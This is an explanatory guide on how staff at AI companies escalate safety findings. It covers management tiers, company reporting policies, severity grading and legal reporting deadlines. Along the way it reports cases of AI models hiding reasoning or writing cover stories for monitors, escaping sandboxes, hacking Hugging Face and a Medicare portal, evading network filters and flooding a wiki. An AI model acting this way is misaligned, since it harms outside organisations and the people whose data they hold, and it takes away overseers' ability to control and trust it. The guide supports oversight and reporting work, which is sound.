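# How high to escalate an AI safety finding inside a company, and when to skip a tier of management

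## What it means to escalate an AI safety finding

Escalating a problem inside a company means taking it to someone with more authority than the person who noticed it. In a company that builds AI models, the problem might be a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous medical advice, a safety test that a team skipped before a launch, or an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) that breaks out of its test environment. Whoever notices it can usually take it to a manager, the manager's manager, an executive, a compliance office, or the board. The choice matters because they differ in how much they know about the problem and what they have the power to stop.

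A *finding* is a specific observation, supported by evidence, that a model, product or process could cause harm. A general worry that the company is moving too fast is not a finding, even if it is well founded. The *finder* is the person who made the finding and has to decide whom to tell.

Most people who see something wrong at work seem to raise it internally first. *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, an open appeal, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to get the problem dealt with in their own organisation. The figure comes from securities cases and counts only people whose reports later succeeded, so it is a rough guide to what AI researchers do.

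### The tiers and the channels beside them

A *tier* is one level of the management line. Titles vary and small companies have fewer tiers, but the line usually starts with the finder, who may be a researcher, an engineer, or a member of a red team (staff who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses). Above the finder is a team lead, who runs the daily work of a handful of people and can often get code changed the same day. A director or vice-president is responsible for several teams and can move staff between them or hold back a product. The chief executive can stop a launch or a training run that a vice-president wants to continue. The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive. It meets rarely and knows little about the daily work, but it is the only tier that can overrule the chief executive.

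More senior managers have more authority but are less familiar with the problem. A team lead may know from memory why a safety filter's threshold was chosen. The chief executive almost certainly doesn't and will have to ask someone, quite possibly the team lead.

Many findings never leave the team because the people nearest the problem repair it without involving senior management, which is called a *quiet fix*. When a finding does need to be escalated, the finder can set a *commitment deadline*, a time by which a tier must accept the finding and name a plan. If the tier misses the deadline, the finding goes one tier up. *Skipping a tier* means taking a finding to a higher tier without first giving it to the one below. *Parallel notice* means openly giving it to the direct manager and a higher tier at the same time, so that the manager knows who else has it.

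Staff can also raise a finding outside the management line, through *side channels* such as a compliance team, a hotline or a designated safety officer. Staff at OpenAI can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous hotline that the team manages. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises leadership on safety decisions, and its board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) by default receives reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on testing and safeguarding its models. Jared Kaplan held the post when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, described the arrangement. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large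 developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

A finder who reports through a side channel chooses to let someone else decide how high the finding should go. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), when a finder uses the hotline, the Compliance team consults subject-matter experts and then decides whether the right people are already handling the matter or whether to take it to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC.

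### Findings, misconduct and disagreement

OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that violates law, regulation or company policy, or that creates a health and safety risk in the workplace. Its examples include fraud, harassment and intentional violations of its AI policies. It separately defines an "AI safety concern" as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Such a concern can be real even if nobody did anything wrong, because a team can follow every procedure and still ship a model that teaches a user how to hide an eating disorder.

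Whether a finding is a defect or misconduct affects who should hear about it. A misconduct investigation involves few people and excludes the accused, while a repair needs the people who built the system, because they know how it works. If a finder presents a defect as somebody's wrongdoing, the engineers who could fix it become suspects and have good reason to stop talking freely.

A finder's legal protection may depend on whether the finding involves illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for a new federal law, partly because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of law. Those laws were little help to the thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter about AI risk in June 2024, because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.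 At least outside California, someone with a serious finding that involves no violation may therefore have less protection than a colleague who reports fraud to a regulator.

AI safety concerns and misconduct can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI counts noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities, as an AI safety concern, and an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct. A missing test can therefore be either, depending on whether someone left it out on purpose. The finder often can't know that at the start, but knowing that the test is missing is enough to report it.

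Disagreement is a separate case, in which the people entitled to make a decision had the relevant facts and an employee thinks they chose wrongly. OpenAI asks its staff to consider whether such a decision had good intent, sound reasoning and real debate behind it, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." A company has an interest in drawing the line between disagreement and a safety incident there, since it is judging its own intentions. But without some line of this kind, every decision an employee disagreed with would become a safety incident.

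The clearest recent example of disagreement comes from the news site Axios. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. People in and around the companies were arguing over whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new models at all. Insiders disagreed about whether the control problems could be fixed. Employees also told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

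OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model for more security work. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that Axios did not name the employees or include any response from executives to the charge about profits. The report is good evidence that the disagreement exists and is widespread, but much weaker evidence about which side is right.

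A team lead can do almost nothing about a disagreement of this kind, such as whether Anthropic should stop training models, so an employee who takes it straight to the chief executive or the board hasn't bypassed anyone who could have acted on it. A hotline is also a poor fit, because a compliance team will probably conclude that the right people are already making the decision. The argument belongs in open debate with the people who set the company's course, and a memo carries more weight if forty researchers sign it than if one does. To report a defect, an employee needs only one transcript that somebody else can reproduce.

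A defect is closed when someone has repaired it and checked the repair. A disagreement about direction, by contrast, may end with the leadership hearing the whole case and deciding against it. A commitment deadline makes little sense for such a disagreement, because nobody can promise to be persuaded by a certain date.

The same Axios report does describe behavior that could be escalated as a finding. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A researcher who has the logs of one such test has a finding, and can take it immediately to the team that runs the monitor. If the researcher attaches the logs to a demand that the company stop training, the monitoring team receives a request it can't grant, and leadership gets an excuse to dismiss the logs as opinion. It is better to send the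 logs and the demand separately, even when the logs are the reason for the demand.

### Too low and too high

A finding goes too low when it stalls with people who can't or won't act on it while the harm continues. OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia fits much of this pattern, although the warning went from one organisation to another. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed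 the email for almost 36 hours. Word reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after the email was sent.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the choice of recipient to a parliamentary hearing in October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said that people "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A finding usually ends up too low this way, because the people who hold it see a technical fault and look for a technical person to tell, and no one asks who would need to know if the fault turned out to matter. Kwon's lesson, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), was that "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

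The case is limited as evidence because the published timeline doesn't show which of OpenAI's tiers knew in August, so the month of delay may have come from the top as easily as from the bottom. OpenAI also found no sign in its review that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, so the delay did less damage than it might have.

Escalating a finding too high can delay the repair and make later warnings less effective. Suppose an engineer discovers that a software update has switched off a safety filter for users who write in Portuguese. The team lead could restore the old settings within the hour. The engineer writes to the chief executive instead, who forwards the message to a vice-president, who asks a director, who asks the team lead. The team lead makes the same repair a day later, and the filter stays off in the meantime. The team lead also learns from senior management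 that the engineer bypassed them over a one-hour job. If the engineer later writes to the chief executive about something worse, the message may get less attention than it deserves. Sources on AI companies contain very little about how often this happens, and the research on its effects comes mainly from other workplaces.

People who weigh only their own interests will tend to escalate a finding too low. Much of the harm from escalating too high falls on the finder, who can see it coming, while most of the harm from escalating too low falls on users and strangers who never learn that anyone knew. Finders also have reason to fear more than embarrassment. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, a charge they deny.

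### Why no single rule works

Most people learn at work to always tell their manager, and for most findings that is right. It doesn't work when the manager caused the problem, has a bonus that depends on the launch, or has no authority over the system at fault. Findings can also get lost on the way up. If a finding must pass through the team lead, the vice-president and the chief executive to reach the board, and each passes on nine of every ten findings that deserve to go higher, the chance that it arrives is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. More than a quarter of the findings that the board ought to see are lost. If each manager passes on seven in ten, about two-thirds are lost. Delays also add up. If each manager takes two days, the finding takes more than a working week to reach the board, which is tolerable for a biased hiring tool in testing but much too long for an agent that is inside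 someone else's network.

A rule of always telling the top removes the attrition but creates a queue. In a company with a thousand technical staff who each make one finding a month, the chief executive would receive nearly fifty every working day. That is too many for one person to read and judge, so someone would have to sort them and send most back to the teams that own the faulty systems. The sorters would be doing the work of the lower tiers, and findings would wait longer to reach the right team. The rule also works only if the top is sound. If the chief executive ordered the launch that the finding calls into question, telling the chief executive does not bring the finding to anyone independent.

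The right height therefore depends on the finding and on the people in between. The companies' published policies name routes but seldom say how high a given finding should go. OpenAI recommends normal working discussion for most safety concerns and lets Compliance involve senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC "as appropriate". Its policy lists the same routes for an engineer with a broken Portuguese filter as for one with an agent loose on a government server. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company, but finds no direct path to the SSC for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. Anthropic's updated reporting policy, posted in March 2026, covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to separate rules. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published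 no reporting policy.

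## Rating the finding by harm, speed and certainty

Two serious findings may need to reach different people. A finder can get a usable rating by asking whom the fault harms and how badly, how many more people it harms each day, whether anyone can undo the harm, whether it is happening now, and how sure the finder is. Company policies help little with this. OpenAI's published policy, for example, has no severity scale. The closest things to a worked-out scale come from software operations and incident-reporting law.

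### Harm and speed

The finder should judge how bad a harm is by the worst outcome that could plausibly follow. A chatbot that tells a few dozen people to mix two cleaning products that together give off toxic gas could kill someone, which is worse than giving a million people the wrong opening hours for a shop. The finder also has to count people who never used the product, such as patients whose records are on a server that an agent breaks into.

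The harm from a delay is roughly the daily rate of harm multiplied by the length of the delay. A fault that injures two people a day will injure six over a three-day weekend, so someone who knows the rate can compare the harm from a slow escalation route with the harm from a fast one. If the model is unreleased, the same fault injures no users until launch, so the launch date is the deadline.

Averages work badly for agents because agents can do a great deal in a short time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions from five days. Because a system can act that fast, the finder can learn little about it from a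 quiet week beforehand.

Some harms affect few people but are permanent. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes 53 cases in which images supplied by ChatGPT users ended up on public image-hosting sites. A host can delete a picture but can't recall the copies that strangers have saved. A filter that wrongly refuses harmless questions may affect far more people, but most of them can ask again once an engineer corrects it. If two findings are otherwise equal, the one whose harm can't be undone should be escalated first.

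When harm is under way, the first call should go to whoever can stop it, who may be junior. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around its network filters during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Telling the chief executive in the first minutes would have helped only if the engineers had lacked the authority or access to end the run. Senior managers needed to know that day, but stopping the run was more urgent.

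### Why certainty gets its own rating

Ranking findings by severity multiplied by probability hides differences in the response they need. Suppose one finding is certain to injure 20 people, while another has a 2 per cent chance of injuring 1,000. Both come to 20 expected injuries. But the first needs a repair, while the second needs an investigation into whether it is real, because the figure will probably then move close to either zero or 1,000.

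A finder can also be sure of one part of a finding and unsure of another. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that by 26 May an internal OpenAI team had noticed models under test exploiting a software vulnerability to reach the open internet. The team could be sure of this, but it could not know that agents would attack an outside company about six weeks later. OpenAI later wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

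Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were, and the Hugging Face credentials that the models found around that time appear to have had nothing to do with the later breach. But the team already knew that models meant to stay inside a sandbox had left it, which was enough reason to close the route to the internet without any prediction about Hugging Face.

A grave but unconfirmed finding may need to go to a higher tier only for permission to investigate, or to stop a system in the meantime. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model is hiding its reasoning from the software that monitors it. To check, she may need another team's logs, a week of a colleague's time, or a pause in a training run. If her team lead can grant these, the finding can stay with the team lead for now, however alarming it is. If only a vice-president can, it should go to the vice-president with a request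 for those specific things. The vice-president can approve the request without believing that the model is deceiving anyone, as long as the suspicion seems worth investigating.

How certain the finder needs to be depends on how disruptive the temporary stop would be. One strange log may be enough to justify pausing a test for an afternoon, but a second person should reproduce the result before the company cancels an announced launch, unless the possible harm is so severe that waiting would be reckless.

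A finder should save the evidence before being certain of the finding. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains the European Commission's reasoning that information pointing to a serious incident is often scattered, short-lived and easy to lose or overwrite. For example, the system may delete its logs while the finder is still confirming the problem.

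### Severity levels and where they fit badly

Software companies usually agree on a set of severity levels before a system fails. Each level specifies who gets called and how fast they must respond, so an engineer who sees a failure at three in the morning has to classify it but doesn't have to decide whether it is worth waking an executive. Security teams use similar levels for intrusions.

PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call staff, publishes its own five-level severity scheme. SEV-1 is a critical problem that warrants telling the public and involving executives. SEV-2 is a critical problem that stops many customers from using the product. Both trigger the company's major-incident process, in which one person commands the response. At SEV-3, the engineers who own the service deal with the problem immediately. At SEV-5, which covers cosmetic bugs, somebody files a ticket.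 Staff who can't decide between two levels must choose the higher one and leave any debate for the review afterwards. That rule is sensible where lowering the level later causes little trouble.

An AI company can borrow much of this scheme. Severity levels set in advance protect the finder, who can point to them when a manager asks why the finder called. The scheme also separates urgency from rank, since a SEV-3 gets immediate attention without involving an executive.

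The definitions fit AI safety findings less well, because they mostly measure whether customers can use the product. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice can still reply quickly and log no errors. The people at risk may also not be customers. Engineers can end an outage by restoring the service, but harmful behavior that a model learned in training may persist after the first few attempts to remove it.

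Some AI findings also matter mainly as a sign of what the system might do next. In September 2026, outside researchers published evidence of roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned model behaviour. Posts on a dormant wiki would rate near the bottom of an outage scale, but these deserved a much higher rating as evidence that agents were writing to outside websites.

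That summer, OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Alignment incidents are cases in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend.

### Legal deadlines that set a minimum height

A few findings have to reach lawyers and senior managers quickly, because the law gives the company a deadline for reporting them to a public authority. A team lead usually can't make that report on the company's behalf, and the lawyers and senior managers need time to decide whether the duty applies.

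California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

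The reporting duty depends on a second term, *critical safety incident*, which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
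- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

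The fourth situation can apply even if no one has been harmed. A researcher with logs of a model writing a cover story for its monitors might have evidence of a critical safety incident, depending on where the model did it and how dangerous the model is. One researcher can't settle that alone. The Act also doesn't define "discovering", so a careful finder will assume that the reporting period starts when the first employee understands the evidence. Under the 24-hour rule, four tiers of management that each held the finding for six hours would use up the whole period.

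SB 53's reporting thresholds are high enough to miss events that almost anyone would call serious. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state found the attack on Hugging Face below the reporting threshold. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A finder who concludes that SB 53 doesn't apply has ruled out only that law's reporting deadline.

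The European Union's rules set more reporting deadlines, and these apply at lower levels of harm. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises those providers. This duty is separate from the one for "high-risk" AI systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). The deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

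BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a reporting deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days after a death. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a single 72-hour deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with the graded deadlines in California and the EU.

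| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
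| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code sets a shorter deadline for a failed power grid than for a death, probably because a grid failure can go on hurting people while the authorities wait to hear about it. A finder has to make the same distinction between severity and speed. The Code also treats certainty separately. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day deadline applies when a signatory reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption, so a company can't wait for proof.

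The two regimes can also treat the same event differently. If a chatbot's wrong advice killed one user, the EU Code's ten-day deadline could apply, but SB 53 probably would not, because the developer hadn't lost control of the model and the toll would be far below 50.

### Most findings cannot go to the top

In autumn 2026 many news sites repeated that AI companies were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 26 September based on unnamed sources. The sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to bypass monitors.

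The number mixes successful attempts with failed ones, and real-world events with internal tests, some of which resembled red-teaming. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. A low rate can still produce a large total if there are enough runs. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in an adversarial test where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts. An escape attempt in a test built to tempt the model is a much weaker finding than the same attempt during ordinary work.

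Even on a low reading of the figure, a chief executive couldn't keep up with the incidents. If the total was 20,000, split evenly between the two companies and spread over three months, each company would have had about 150 incidents per working day.

People near the bottom of the company have to do much of the sorting, because they can see when a thousand odd test runs have one cause and amount to one finding. That can leave few enough findings for senior managers to read. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested the allegations and that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the company's reply that the suit singles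 it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. An executive could read 80 reports individually if the people below had picked the right ones.

Governments will face the same problem when they receive reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists the triage of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

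### Four findings graded

A broken test script is usually trivial, but the finder should check how it fails. If it crashes, everyone can see that the test didn't run. If it silently passes every model, the company may have released something relying on a test that never worked, which makes the finding closer in seriousness to a skipped evaluation.

A skipped evaluation is harder to rate because the missing test was supposed to measure the danger. The finder can be certain that the test was skipped without knowing anything about the harm. SB 53 adds a legal reason to involve senior staff. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks and summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good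 faith, but this becomes harder to rely on once someone has reported the gap.

| Finding | Whom it harms | Speed and reversibility | Certainty | Legal clock | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test script crashes on some inputs | Nobody outside the team | Not growing; engineers can rerun the tests | High | None | Low: the script's owner repairs it |
| A live chatbot gives wrong medicine doses | Users and people in their care, who could die | Happening now, with more people exposed each day; nobody can undo a death | High that the doses are wrong, low on how many people follow them | EU Code: 10 days after a death, 15 after serious harm to health | High: someone must block the answers the same day |
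| A team skipped a required evaluation | Unknown until someone runs the test | Before launch, usually slow and easy to correct; after launch, possibly neither | High that the test is missing, none about its result | No incident clock for the omission alone; SB 53 bars misleading statements about compliance | Provisionally high: someone must be able to hold the launch or restrict the model until the test is done |
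| An agent is reaching outside systems | Other organisations and the people whose data they hold | Can spread within hours; nobody can recall stolen data | High that it got out, low on what it did there | EU Code: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; SB 53: 15 days or 24 hours if it qualifies | Critical: engineers stop it at once, and senior and legal staff hear the same day |

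## The routes upward in AI companies and in law

A finding's grade indicates roughly how high it should go, but whether it gets there depends on the routes the company offers and who controls them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading AI companies known to have published the policies behind these routes. OpenAI accepts almost any safety concern but lets its Compliance team decide how high to send it. Anthropic's published policy sends a report straight to a senior executive but covers only one set of commitments.

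### How a finding travels at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI learns that her team is about to launch a model without a bioweapons test that the company's Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) classes this as an AI safety concern. It says that staff often do best to raise such concerns in ordinary work, such as a research discussion or a launch review, because judging them can be "a high context endeavor". People who know the model and the launch plan may need only five minutes to settle a question that would take an outsider a week. For instance, the team lead may know that another group ran the test last month. This reasoning is weaker when the people with the context are the ones who dropped the test.

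OpenAI expects managers to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly through the reporting pathways. A manager who hears about the missing test and does nothing therefore neglects a written duty, although the company doesn't define "promptly".

Staff can take a safety concern to Compliance or to the Integrity Line, OpenAI's hotline, at any time, so the engineer doesn't have to wait for her manager. OpenAI (2026) says in the announcement accompanying the policy that it introduced the round-the-clock hotline in April 2024. The hotline takes spoken and written reports, and Compliance can use it to question anonymous reporters without learning who they are.

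Compliance then decides how high the concern goes, mainly by asking whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, rather than by judging whether the model is dangerous. If they aren't, the concern may go to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC, but the engineer can't choose among these, and the policy gives no criteria for the choice. She can help by addressing Compliance's question in her report. Reporting that the vice-president approved the launch on Tuesday without knowing the test was missing gives Compliance a clear reason to escalate, whereas it has little to go on if she reports only that the model is unsafe.

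Even if the finding reaches OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the launch may go ahead, because the company's leadership, which ranks below only the board, can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove this power.

OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, and it promises less than it does for misconduct. When someone reports misconduct, such as accounting fraud, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the report, interviews the people involved, and may notify the board's Audit Committee. The process for safety concerns, such as a missing bioweapons test, has no time targets. Compliance promises to tell an anonymous reporter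 when the review has ended, and OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction. If the launch is a week away, the engineer should put the date in the first line of her report, because the process sets no deadline.

This difference gives the engineer an incentive to allege that her colleagues dropped the test on purpose, since OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct, which would get her the firmer timetable. Without evidence, she would be making them suspects just to get a faster reply. OpenAI also doesn't protect people who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading.

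The policy also protects good-faith reports to public authorities, but its list of outside recipients doesn't include independent safety organisations. That omission matters because OpenAI accused the three researchers dismissed in autumn 2026 of sharing confidential information with such an organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

### How a report travels at Anthropic

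On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes three main channels for staff with safety concerns:

- an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services
- a general forum for suggesting safety improvements
- an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)

The published noncompliance policy, which Anthropic revised in February 2026, covers only RSP violations.

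An Anthropic researcher who finds that a team skipped a test required by the RSP can start much closer to the top than the engineer at OpenAI. Her report goes to the RSO by default, but she can choose another senior leader instead. The board receives updates every quarter and must hear promptly about any report that is substantiated and material. Someone, probably in management, has to judge whether a report meets both conditions. Until that person decides, the board may not learn of the report before its next quarterly update.

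An informal conversation does not count as a report under this policy. If the researcher mentions the missing test to her team lead over lunch, the team lead may well fix it, and for many findings that is enough. But she can't assume that the RSO or the board will ever hear of it. If she wants a record, she has to use the formal route and make clear that she is reporting a suspected violation.

Anthropic first published the policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that version also sent reports to the RSO by default, with anonymous reports going through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports about the RSO's own behaviour went to Anthropic's President. The revised policy lets a researcher choose another senior leader, which is useful if she has nothing to accuse the RSO of but doubts that he will act, though the person she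 chooses is still part of the company's leadership.

The researcher also needs to know which document required the test. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. It covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, while the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A team that skips a cyber test might therefore breach the framework without breaching the RSP. The commitments also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, so the researcher should check that the test was still required when the team skipped it.

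Some serious findings don't fit any of the three channels neatly. A chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses probably doesn't breach the RSP, and it isn't quite a "harmful use", since the user may be asking an innocent question. The finding would qualify for the improvements forum, but that may be too slow while people are following the advice. The emergency system is the better choice because it is the only one of the three built for speed.

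### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared what AI companies had made public about internal reporting. In its code of conduct, which also covers Google DeepMind, Google lists channels for raising concerns and promises that employees and the extended workforce won't face retaliation. Meta's code mentioned a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public couldn't retrieve, although Meta linked to its reporting line. xAI had said its employees could raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies.

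None of the three had published a dedicated policy by then, and none appears to have done so since. For its summer 2026 grades, the Future of Life Institute relied on survey answers from Google and Meta, a harassment policy from Meta, and xAI's answers from the previous edition. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Someone there who wants a launch stopped may have to ask who has that power before deciding where to send the finding.

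Microsoft appears in neither edition of the index. Its public code of conduct gives staff a way to report concerns, including anonymously, but the code covers the whole business and is not a safety escalation policy.

Employees can usually read internal policies that outsiders can't, but many don't seem to know them. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former staff and contractors interviewed did not know of or understand their company's reporting system. At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on it. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Employees still have reason to look up the policy before they have a finding to report, when reading it won't suggest that anything is wrong.

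### What outside assessors criticise

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy soon after publication. The document had grown from three pages to 13, and in a preliminary assessment AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of the group's 13 earlier recommendations. AIWI still found no way to appeal an outcome, and it couldn't tell how independent Compliance was from the legal team, HR and executives.

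The lack of an appeal matters because Compliance decides how high a report goes. If Compliance wrongly concludes that the right people are already deciding about the skipped test, the engineer has no published way to get someone else to review that conclusion. She has to return to the management line or go outside the company.

OpenAI reportedly told AIWI that it had already begun revising the policy when the group's assessment arrived. Earlier answers to a Future of Life Institute survey address independence more directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said in 2025 that their whistleblowing functions could investigate reports about senior management and hire outside experts without approval. These are the companies' own accounts, and OpenAI's offers limited reassurance to someone with a safety finding because its later policy says that reviews of safety concerns aren't formal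 investigations.

AIWI's criticisms of Anthropic were more tentative. In December 2025 it wanted to know how the RSP policy related to Anthropic's unpublished policies, which research partners could use the channel, and what legal basis the company had for calling internal RSP reports protected. It praised Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system.

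The Future of Life Institute also scores each company's whistleblowing policy. It rates 29 items from 0 to 10, using standards that include the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and gives 0 where it has no information. The table combines the overall scores from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) with the 2026 scores most relevant to how high a finding can be escalated.

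| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, summer 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial person or department receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
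| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these scores seem inconsistent with the policies. OpenAI gets full marks for acknowledgement and feedback, but its target deadlines apply only to misconduct. AIWI also gave it credit for these deadlines without mentioning that limit. The institute gives OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, even though the Integrity Line offers it.

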